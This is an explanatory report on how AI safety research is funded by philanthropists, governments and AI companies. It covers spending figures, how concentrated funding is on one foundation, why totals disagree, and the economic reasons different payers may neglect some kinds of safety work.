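# Who pays for AI safety research: philanthropy, governments and AI companies as funding channels

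## What AI safety research costs and how money reaches it

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Some researchers work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend. Others work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, or on evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies. The field also includes some security work, such as stopping thieves from copying a powerful model. For most of the field's short history, a handful of private donors paid for nearly all of the research. Governments, AI companies and people who grew rich from AI companies now fund it too.

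### Where the money goes

A small group spends most of its budget on staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that worked mainly on the mathematics of aligning very capable systems. It had seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and a budget of $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early survey of spending. That is $250,000 per fellow, including costs other than salary. MIRI's tax returns have shown total expenses of about 1.6 times wages. At that ratio, the 2016 budget splits roughly as follows.

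| Item | Approximate sum per year |
|---|---|
| Wages for researchers and other staff | $1.1 million |
| Payroll taxes, insurance, office, travel, events, computing | $650,000 |
| Total | $1.75 million |

Theory is among the cheaper kinds of AI safety research. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs experiments on language models, has had expenses of about 3.3 times its wages. At that ratio, a group with MIRI's wage bill would need about $3.6 million a year. Computing power probably explains part of the extra expense, since experimenters must rent processors or buy credits to use a company's models.

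Researchers at companies cost even more. AI Impacts very roughly estimated their cost at $300,000 each in 2016, including overheads and computing. It warned that a researcher who moved from a thinly funded nonprofit to OpenAI could add about ten times as much to recorded spending without doing ten times as much work. Spending is therefore an unreliable measure of effort, especially for comparing companies with nonprofits.

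Funders also pay for training programmes, which bring new people into the field, and for new organisations, which can start with little money. Timaeus, a research group, started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people who gave through the funding platform Manifund, according to *Regranting in 2026*. Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, raised $150,000 on Manifund to fund its work between larger grants.

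### Four channels and eight forms

Money reaches AI safety research through four channels. The first is private philanthropy, where the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Governments pay through research councils and bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and also funds outside research. AI companies employ their own safety researchers and make some grants to outsiders. The fourth channel is donors whose wealth comes from AI companies, chiefly founders and staff who hold shares. These channels overlap. For example, *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of who gives what, includes the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI.

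Within each channel, money can take several forms, and the form settles a good deal about who decides what.

| Form | How it works | What the payer decides | What others decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| General support | A sum for an organisation's work as a whole | How much to give and whether to renew | Topics, hiring and pace |
| Project grant | Money for one described piece of work | Topic, budget and end date | Methods and conclusions |
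| Request for proposals | A public call that names topics and invites applications | Topics, rules and winners | Which ideas to put forward |
| Regranting | A donor gives a budget to a third party, who picks the recipients | Who the regrantor is and the size of the budget | The regrantor chooses the grants |
| Prize | Payment for solving a problem, after the event | The problem and the test of success | Methods; entrants also carry the cost of failure |
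| Contract | Payment for a specific product, such as a test or a report | The product, the deadline and often the right to publish | How to do the work |
| Donated computing | Processor time or free use of a company's models | Which machines or models, for how long, on what terms | The experiments that fit those terms |
| A company's own research staff | Salaries inside the firm | Hiring, priorities, access to unreleased models, publication | Whatever managers leave to the researchers |

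The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024, received both restricted and unrestricted funding. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The European Union funded its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, and required a list of "deliverables". *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes staff producing what the grant required while trying to protect time for the questions they thought important. Later, large unrestricted grants from Open Philanthropy let researchers set up their own teams on topics they chose.

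Sandberg worked there, admits some bias in his account, and like any researcher has reason to prefer money without conditions. But he also quotes a complaint made when funding was short, that "we have to chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work as a result, so his view is not only hindsight.

Regranting suits a donor who has money but neither the time nor the contacts to find small recipients. Manifund gives specialists budgets of $100,000 or more, from which they make quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to *Manifund 2025 regrants*. Many good recipients are not registered charities. Examples in *Why self fund your regranting* include independent researchers, people who need money for travel or a career change, and organisations too new to have the paperwork. Donors can exercise very little control over the grants. In January 2022 Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype,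 gave the computer scientist Scott Aaronson $200,000 to distribute among charitable organisations of his choice. The only guidance was a stated hope that his choices would bear on humanity's survival and flourishing. Aaronson (2022) invited his blog's readers to apply in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*.

At the other extreme, a funder can help create the organisation it funds. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, offered roughly $40 million over five months for anything from model credits to founding a research organisation, and relied on applicants to come forward. A year later the same funder, under its new name, had closed a request for proposals and was putting more of its effort into identifying gaps in the field, recruiting founders and helping them start organisations to fill those gaps. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*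 (2026) explains that important gaps had attracted no good applications. This approach takes far more staff time per dollar. It also gives the funder more say over what researchers work on than any other kind of grant, and makes the funder's role fairly similar to that of a company hiring a team.

### Effective altruism and its route to AI

Many of the early donors and researchers had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose the causes and charities where giving does the most good. At first it focused mainly on global poverty. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10% of their earnings to charities they judge effective. Ord was also a senior researcher at FHI, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, so the movement's connection with AI came partly from shared offices.

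One argument for funding AI safety research is that a small chance of averting an enormous disaster can do more good per dollar, in expectation, than a near-certain but modest benefit. MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013, was already pitching itself to donors as "optimal philanthropy" in 2010.

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy and had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the fullest early statement from a large funder. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* judged the cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability.

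On importance, he estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, by which he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought such systems could cause a global catastrophe through misuse or accident, and that the stakes outweighed the low odds. On neglectedness, he found that only a few organisations were working on the problem. Most were connected to effective altruism, and few of their staff were experienced machine learning researchers.

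His main doubt had been whether early technical work would be useful, because he had long suspected that AI methods would change too much before the danger arrived. He became less doubtful for two reasons. If transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, current methods were more likely to still matter when it did. He had also learned from researchers about open problems that were worth studying whenever it arrived. He called much of this reasoning "highly debatable", and worried that publicity about AI risk could lead to premature or harmful regulation. He still thought the risk suited philanthropy, which can support a field for decades before it produces results.

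### The early donors, 2007 to 2017

Technology entrepreneurs kept the Singularity Institute going, often through matching challenges, in which a large donor matches other people's gifts dollar for dollar. In May 2007 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, backed a $400,000 challenge, which Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) publicised. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) records that in December 2010 Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile software startup, offered to match gifts up to $125,000. Tallinn explained that he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously. Supporters met the target, which gave MIRI $250,000 towards its 2011 operations.

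MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 and Tallinn personally with $1,631,447 over the institute's whole history. Tallinn's figure includes matching funds. Each total is less than MIRI's budget for 2016 alone.

James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it started FHI. By Sandberg's figures, Martin's school at Oxford gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for work on systemic risk in insurance, which was useful but "not a natural fit", and private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. These sums come to around £400,000 a year, and much of the money paid for work unrelated to AI, which became a main subject at FHI only from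 about 2011. Cambridge University gained a sister institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), in 2012.

The first very large gift came from Elon Musk, who had publicly praised Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter on research priorities. On 15 January CSER (2015) reported that Musk, one of its advisers, had provided $10 million for a worldwide grants programme, mostly for technical research.

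The institute requested proposals and drew nearly 300 applicants. In July it chose 37 projects and planned to award them about $7 million in total over up to three years, an average of less than $200,000 each. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes work on learning human preferences from behaviour, on AI systems that can explain their decisions, on human control of weapons and on the economic effects of AI. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge. The institute held back $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas later looked most promising.

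Only $6 million of Musk's $10 million was available for that round, which was not enough to fund everything the reviewers wanted, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains how the funding terms shaped the research. Musk's money had to be paid out equally over three years, at $2 million a year, so the programme could not spend its whole budget if it chose any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's money avoided this problem, and some applicants agreed to lengthen their projects.

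Overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, could not exceed 15%. The organisers also told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that pressure to keep budgets low was one cause, and that it partly explained why the winners included little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. This is a guess, because Open Philanthropy never got to ask the applicants who withdrew.

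The same document shows that the field was small and that funders and applicants often belonged to the same circle. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded Anthropic, helped review applications. One applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid adviser. The director of MIRI, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. These ties do not show that a bad project won, and Open Philanthropy thought the review panel had chosen on quality.

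A gift this large took time to turn into research. AI Impacts assumed that, because university administration is slow, recipients of the 2015 grants spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. It estimated that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014 (nearly all of it at FHI and MIRI), $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and guessed at $10.5 million for 2017. These figures exclude mainstream computer science research that was done for other reasons but might have helped with safety.

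By May 2016 Musk had shifted his time and significant funding to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size in the area, so Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority for the year. The Future of Life Institute had helped to persuade Karnofsky, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an article about a further grant for a new centre around the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

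In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million and made a far larger grant to OpenAI. *Timeline of AI safety* records three other sources of funding that opened that year. Tallinn began to fund grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, effective altruists launched the Long-Term Future Fund for smaller donors, and people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency gave to MIRI.

FHI's next grant from Open Philanthropy, £13.3 million in 2018, was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Much of it went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later froze hiring.

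*AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving alone gave about $400 million in 2025, some sixty times what the whole field spent in 2016. At that scale, it matters a great deal how much each channel pays out rather than promises, and what the money buys, given that FHI could not spend its largest grant. It also matters which funders will keep paying after a market crash, an election or a change of interest like Musk's. Since a rule about budgets could tilt the choice of topics in 2015, another important question is how far funders with much more at stake influence what researchers study and report.

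## Financial records: how much each channel gives

In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations to start), and in 2025 it committed $351 million. By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

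In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, chief executive Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically, because staff might put their time into starting new organisations. By May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* forecast about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone, plus more from dozens of other funders whom Coefficient advises. Other funders' forecasts for 2026 also deserve some caution, since the largest funder's outlook changed this much in two months.

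AI's share of Coefficient's giving is also growing. The $351 million was about a third of what it directed to all causes in 2025. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. AI would be about half of that total.

Even this one funder has at least four defensible totals for 2025. The first row below comes from Berger's letter, and the database figures come from *AI safety funder bulletin*.

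| What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants by the technical AI safety team | $46 million | $157 million |
| Public database, main AI fund only | – | $324 million |
| Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million |
| Public database, main AI fund plus a fund for global catastrophic risks | – | $409 million |

The estimate of about $400 million for 2025, used in the previous section, is the broadest of these. The $168 million and $351 million figures are the best pair for measuring growth, since Coefficient counted the same kinds of work both times. The broad figure is probably fairer for comparisons with other funders, because most of them do not separate technical research from other work on AI risk.

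### The other philanthropic funders

The bulletin, which Manifund updated on 1 November 2026, lists thirteen funders. Many of its figures are best guesses based on public information, and the 2026 column mixes completed grants with plans.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Forecast by a senior member of staff |
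| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit of its plan for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
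| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Organisers' forecast for their first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million | Grants so far, extrapolated to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not listed | $10 million | A year's share of €50 million over three to seven years |
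| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Donations so far, extrapolated to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Money left when the old fund closed |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1,852 million** | |

Longview mainly advises rich donors, so most of the money in its row belongs to those donors. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also gives to animal welfare and other causes, and its $100 million may include some money for them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Dustin Moskovitz.

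Published grant records account for roughly $366 million, or a fifth, of the $1.85 billion total for 2026. By mid-October Coefficient's public database listed $287 million for the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $63 million, and BlueDot and Manifund had together reported about $16 million by 1 November. Records lag behind decisions, so the true figure is certainly higher than $366 million, but nobody outside these organisations can yet check most of the $1.85 billion.

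The table also leaves out some smaller funders. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that one of its funds granted just over $1 million in six months. Adding a few more funders of this size would barely change the total.

### How concentrated the money is

To find Coefficient's share, divide its giving by the total for all the listed funders. In millions of dollars, the sum for 2025 is:

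409 ÷ (409 + 60 + 35 + 30 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 1.2) = 409 ÷ 566.2 = 72%

On these figures, the field depends on one funder for 54% of its philanthropic money in 2026 (1,000 ÷ 1,852), a smaller share than the year before.

The 2025 share is fairly robust. No figure is available for Astralis that year, but it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it deployed all of that in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 69%. Using Coefficient's narrower figure of $351 million also gives 69%.

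The 2026 share is much less certain. Longview may miss a target that no longer appears on its website, and the OpenAI Foundation may pay out little for AI safety before the end of the year. Besides financing Coefficient, Moskovitz gave $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and planned to give about $5 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons. A measure of how far the field depends on his fortune would include those gifts as well as Coefficient's.

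| Change to the 2026 figures | Sum, in millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 ÷ 1,852 | 54% |
| Count Moskovitz's other gifts with Coefficient's | 1,034 ÷ 1,852 | 56% |
| Longview directs $60 million, as in 2025 | 1,000 ÷ 1,712 | 58% |
| The OpenAI Foundation pays nothing for AI safety | 1,000 ÷ 1,602 | 62% |
| All three changes | 1,034 ÷ 1,462 | 71% |

The last row is a pessimistic case, since Longview expects to give substantially more and the OpenAI Foundation is preparing grants. But it shows that most of the apparent fall in concentration depends on two funders doing what they have said they hope to do.

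Coefficient directs money for other donors as well as Good Ventures. In 2025, the other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it gave to all causes. Coefficient's share of the total counts all the money it directs, so it is somewhat larger than the share that comes from the couple who fund Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving has itself described this concentration as a problem. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Coefficient was slow to expand technical grants, and welcomes a smaller fund's independent support for such work. It also reports that many of Coefficient's leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. Organizations across the field cannot all achieve this while one funder supplies more than half of the total.

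### Why counts disagree

Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. A count of commitments includes the full amount, at least $138 million, immediately. If Coefficient pays in equal yearly parts, the two organisations will receive about $58 million in the first year. Counts of commitments therefore exceed current research spending when giving is growing, and can fall in later years while recipients are still spending the money.

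The gap is even wider at the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", its term for helping society to withstand AI's risks. In June 2026 the foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* reported that it was working to finalise more than $130 million in resilience grants. By late September the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy reporting cited in the bulletin. On 1 November it had still not published a list of its resilience grants. A reader could find an announcement or record to support putting the foundation's AI safety giving for 2026 at zero, $130 million, $250 million or $1 billion, although the $1 billion figure would be wrong because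 it includes medical research.

Coefficient's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It also omits the Redwood grant and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These three grants total at least $240 million, about as much as the database showed for Coefficient's entire main AI fund in 2026, so it left out about half the money.

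Smaller funders also publish inconsistent totals. The Long-Term Future Fund's database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while a chart from the same organisation shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. Funders also revise their records. Over two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient's catastrophic risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, probably because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants.

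When funders regrant or pool money, the same dollar can be counted twice. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million for three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, more than a third of all donations on the platform up to November. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons.

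These three overlaps add up to $16 million at most, less than 1% of the 2026 total. Money that advisers direct is harder to trace, because Longview and Coefficient may both have advised a donor whose gift also appears under a third name.

Recipients' figures can also overlap with funders' figures. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to a research nonprofit from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. All three already have rows in the table above, so adding FAR.AI's $30 million would count much of it twice.

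The definition of AI safety probably affects each channel's share most. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical help to cyberdefence, giving priority to operators of essential American services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The money would help protect people from AI-enabled attacks, but most of it appears to pay for using AI products rather than for research into making AI systems safe. It is better to leave it out, because including it would cut Coefficient's share for 2026 to 35% even though safety researchers would have gained no new source of funds.

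Estimates of philanthropic funding for AI safety differ in what they include. Coefficient estimated that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times the amount given to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI that year. Manifund's total for 2025 falls within the same range, at $566 million, even though Coefficient's commitments doubled between the two years. The 2024 estimate must include more kinds of work, or more donors, than Manifund's table does.

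### Testing a larger total

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, has spent years mapping the groups that warn of catastrophe from AI and the donors behind them. In November, Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism had given more than $1 billion. Besides Moskovitz and Tallinn, the circle included Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited her work when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

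Her October 2026 map put the total at $2.879 billion and excluded $868 million as uncertain. Including that money would raise the total by 30%, to about $3.75 billion.

Other records allow a rough check on her 2025 figure:

| Source of money | Approximate sum |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, 2017 to 2023 (part of the last year) | $307 million |
| Coefficient's commitments, 2024 and 2025 | $519 million |
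| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019 to early 2023 | $30 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 and 2025 | $76 million |
| Longview and Macroscopic, 2025 | $90 million |
| Total | $1,022 million |

This leaves out part of 2023, all of Bankman-Fried's grants and most of Buterin's, so "more than $1 billion" was a sound and perhaps cautious figure for late 2025.

The newer figure is harder to check. Adding Manifund's full forecast for 2026 to the sum above gives $2.87 billion, almost exactly Weiss-Blatt's total. The match must be partly luck, because the forecast includes money that funders had not yet promised in October, and the older records have gaps. Still, a total between $2 billion and $4 billion looks right for philanthropic giving to date.

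Manifund's own database, Trace, falls in the same range. It covered $2.8 billion at its launch in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion by 1 November. Some of the increase was presumably new giving, and some came from older grants the compilers had just found. Manifund warns that software assigned most of the labels that separate AI safety from other causes, and that some totals are guesses. For example, Trace puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving at $47 million since the fund started, but identifies individual grants for only 9% of that.

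Weiss-Blatt's total is therefore plausible as a measure of money, but it does not show how much donors have spent on AI safety research, because the network she maps includes think tanks and groups campaigning for strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI. The whole sum cannot support Sacks's claim about public opinion either, since organisations such as Redwood spend their grants on experiments. To test his claim, someone would have to separate out the money for campaigning and public communication, then check whether it changed people's minds.

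### Governments and companies

Public and corporate grants for AI safety are harder to add up, because the programmes run for different periods and often share funders. Some of the main programmes with published sums are below.

| Programme | Who pays | Sum | Period or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute with companies and philanthropists | Over £27 million | Pooled fund |
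| Safety research programme at the US National Science Foundation | US government, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy | $20 million | 2023 and 2024 |
| AI Forge | Two US research agencies | About $1.5 million per award | One year; applications open in November 2026 |
| Joint call on multi-agent safety | Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, a British research agency and others | Up to $10 million | Closed in August 2026 |
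| AI Safety Fund | Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Over $10 million | Established in 2023, mostly distributed |
| Mercor AI Safety Fund | Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data | $5 million | Committed in September 2026 |
| Computing for British research on the safety and security of AI agents | Nvidia | "Valued at $250 million" | Committed in October 2026, over five years |

Most of these are small compared with recent philanthropy. The Alignment Project's whole fund is about half the size of Coefficient's grant to Epoch AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the fund's contributors, so counting it all as government money would overstate the public share.

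Nvidia's donation averages $50 million a year, which would place Nvidia among the larger funders. But the donation consists of computing power, which researchers cannot use to pay wages, and its dollar value depends on the price Nvidia sets for its own product.

The table leaves out the staff of government institutes and ordinary university research that happens to make AI safer. Nobody knows how to price that university research. A 2023 estimate ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending mainly on whether it counted only academics connected to effective altruism or other academics as well.

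The largest gap in the records is AI companies' spending on their own safety staff, which they mostly do not disclose. The same 2023 estimate gives a total of $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller British company, Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The total is based on a guess that the four employed between 25 and 95 safety researchers altogether, multiplied by a cost of $300,000 to $600,000 per person, about twice their salaries.

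That multiplier was a compromise between MIRI's ratio of 1.6 and Redwood's of 3.3. Companies that test their own large models probably resemble Redwood more than MIRI, which is a group of mathematicians. At Redwood's ratio, the same researchers would have cost about $53 million. The headcounts were also guesses, and any error in them causes an error in the total.

This estimate is far too old to use for 2026 spending, and updating it by the same method would require current staff numbers. At $600,000 each, about 940 company researchers would cost as much as the listed philanthropists gave in total in 2025. Whether companies employ that many depends partly on who counts as a safety researcher. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both less likely to produce harmful text and a better product, so a company could reasonably book the cost under safety or product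 development. The records therefore do not show whether companies or philanthropists spend more on AI safety research.

Companies' investment in building AI is much better documented. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of $376 billion in 2025 and $497 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which adds up figures from their filings. In 2025 the four companies invested about $660 for every dollar that the listed philanthropists gave to AI safety. For 2026 the figure will be about $380 if the last quarter matches the third and every philanthropic forecast proves correct. International Business Times' *The AI Buildout Could Cost $10 Trillion* (2026) reports a study's estimate that AI infrastructure will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or around $1.3 trillion a year.

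At the third quarter's pace, the four companies invest as much in about 32 hours as Weiss-Blatt's map records in total. Such comparisons are only a rough guide to the balance between capabilities and safety. The filings do not separate AI from other data centres, which inflates the figure for AI. They also leave out the salaries of AI researchers and the investments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety research may also need far less equipment.

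## Economic arguments: who should pay, and whom to persuade

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to exclude people who did not pay. Street lighting is a common example, and published safety research often fits the description. If a team publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, every developer can adopt it, and people who never paid for the work become safer.

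A profit-seeking company funds a project only if its own gain exceeds the cost. Suppose two projects each cost $10 million and do $100 million of good. The first makes the company's chatbot more reliable, and extra sales let the company keep $30 million of the benefit. The second guards against an accident that could happen at any developer, so most of the benefit goes to rivals and the public, and the company keeps only $5 million. The company will fund the first project and turn down the second, though both do equal good.

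Let B be a project's total benefit, C its cost and s the share of the benefit that the company keeps. Society gains if B > C, but the company gains only if sB > C. Companies will therefore neglect any project whose cost lies between sB and B. The smaller s is, the more projects fall in that range.

Many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, which keeps s small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Knowledge also spreads beyond the company that paid for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this spread, together with high upfront costs, probably results in too little exploratory safety research.

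*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition pushes the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier, however, may invest too little, because nobody pays it for all the value its safety work creates further down the supply chain.

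Competition between developers can widen the gap. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into a preference for earlier profits, a risk of disaster that everyone shares, and the prize for arriving first. The shared risk creates the same public-good problem, since a company that slows down bears the cost of the delay but gets only part of the added safety. The prize for arriving first increases the cost of delay.

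Companies do have selfish reasons to be careful. They can lose customers' trust if their products are dangerous, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges. The report also found that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so the prediction that companies will underinvest rests on theory and on evidence from other industries.

### What each channel is likely to neglect

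The same reasoning applies to other payers once "profit" becomes "whatever this payer cares about".

| Channel | What the payer gains | What it will tend to underfund | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Better products, a good reputation, compliance with the law | Work that mainly helps others or could embarrass the company | Failures that arise when different companies' AI agents interact |
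| Governments | Safety for their own citizens, and spending they can defend | Speculative ideas, and benefits that go mostly abroad | Mathematical theories of agency that few academic reviewers know |
| Private philanthropy | Progress on the donor's chosen cause | Work that needs enormous computing power or access to unreleased models | Training a model as large as the leading ones by a safer method |
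| Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies | The same, plus the value of their shares | Work that could reduce that value | Research to support a legal limit on the largest training runs |

The best evidence concerns companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving the use of human feedback, 24% about interpretability and only 3% about designs meant to be safe from the start. One paper studied "model organisms", simple models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault. None dealt mainly with interactions between AI systems.

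Delaney and colleagues attribute these gaps to reputation, regulation and usefulness. It is clear whom to blame when a single system fails, but not when a failure comes from several systems interacting. A company that builds a deceptive model in its laboratory may alarm the public, encourage new regulation and create evidence that it knew of a danger, which could hurt it in a negligence case. Human feedback, by contrast, makes chatbots both less offensive and more helpful.

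A count of published papers misses work that companies keep private, and this one's search terms also missed some DeepMind research on groups of agents. The gap may have narrowed since, as companies now sell agents that have to interact with each other. Google DeepMind also helped fund the joint call on multi-agent safety, although it shared the cost with a charity and a government agency, as one would expect for a public good.

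Company research also tends to stop at a product's release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers covered high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. The paper attributes this to commercial incentives, but the share at the universities was only 6%. Lack of data may explain more of the universities' shortfall, since only the companies have records of how people use their models and what goes wrong.

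The prediction about governments has at least one clear exception. A British agency designed to take risks put £59 million into trying to build AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, a goal that some of Delaney's reviewers considered particularly ambitious. Such an agency can evidently fund ideas that ordinary review panels might reject.

### The case for government

Governments can pay on a scale that few donors can match. In *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016) report that the federal government provided 63% of research money at American doctoral universities from 2010 to 2014. The total from all sources was $52.2 billion in 2014. Elected governments also have a better claim than rich donors to decide which risks a whole population should run.

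Governments can also tax whoever creates the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, should pay for safety research. Such a tax would also make risky development a little more expensive.

The main difficulty is that officials may not know what to buy. In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) designed an early proposal around this problem. He thought governments could not stop AI research, because the work needs little equipment and armies want the results. He wanted the United States to support "friendly AI" instead, meaning AI that would not use its autonomy to endanger people.

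He doubted that officials could write requirements for such a system, or even define success well enough to offer a prize. He proposed copying the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would judge proposals and choose those that would both advance AI and include safeguards. The programme would start "quite modest and inexpensive" and grow if it worked.

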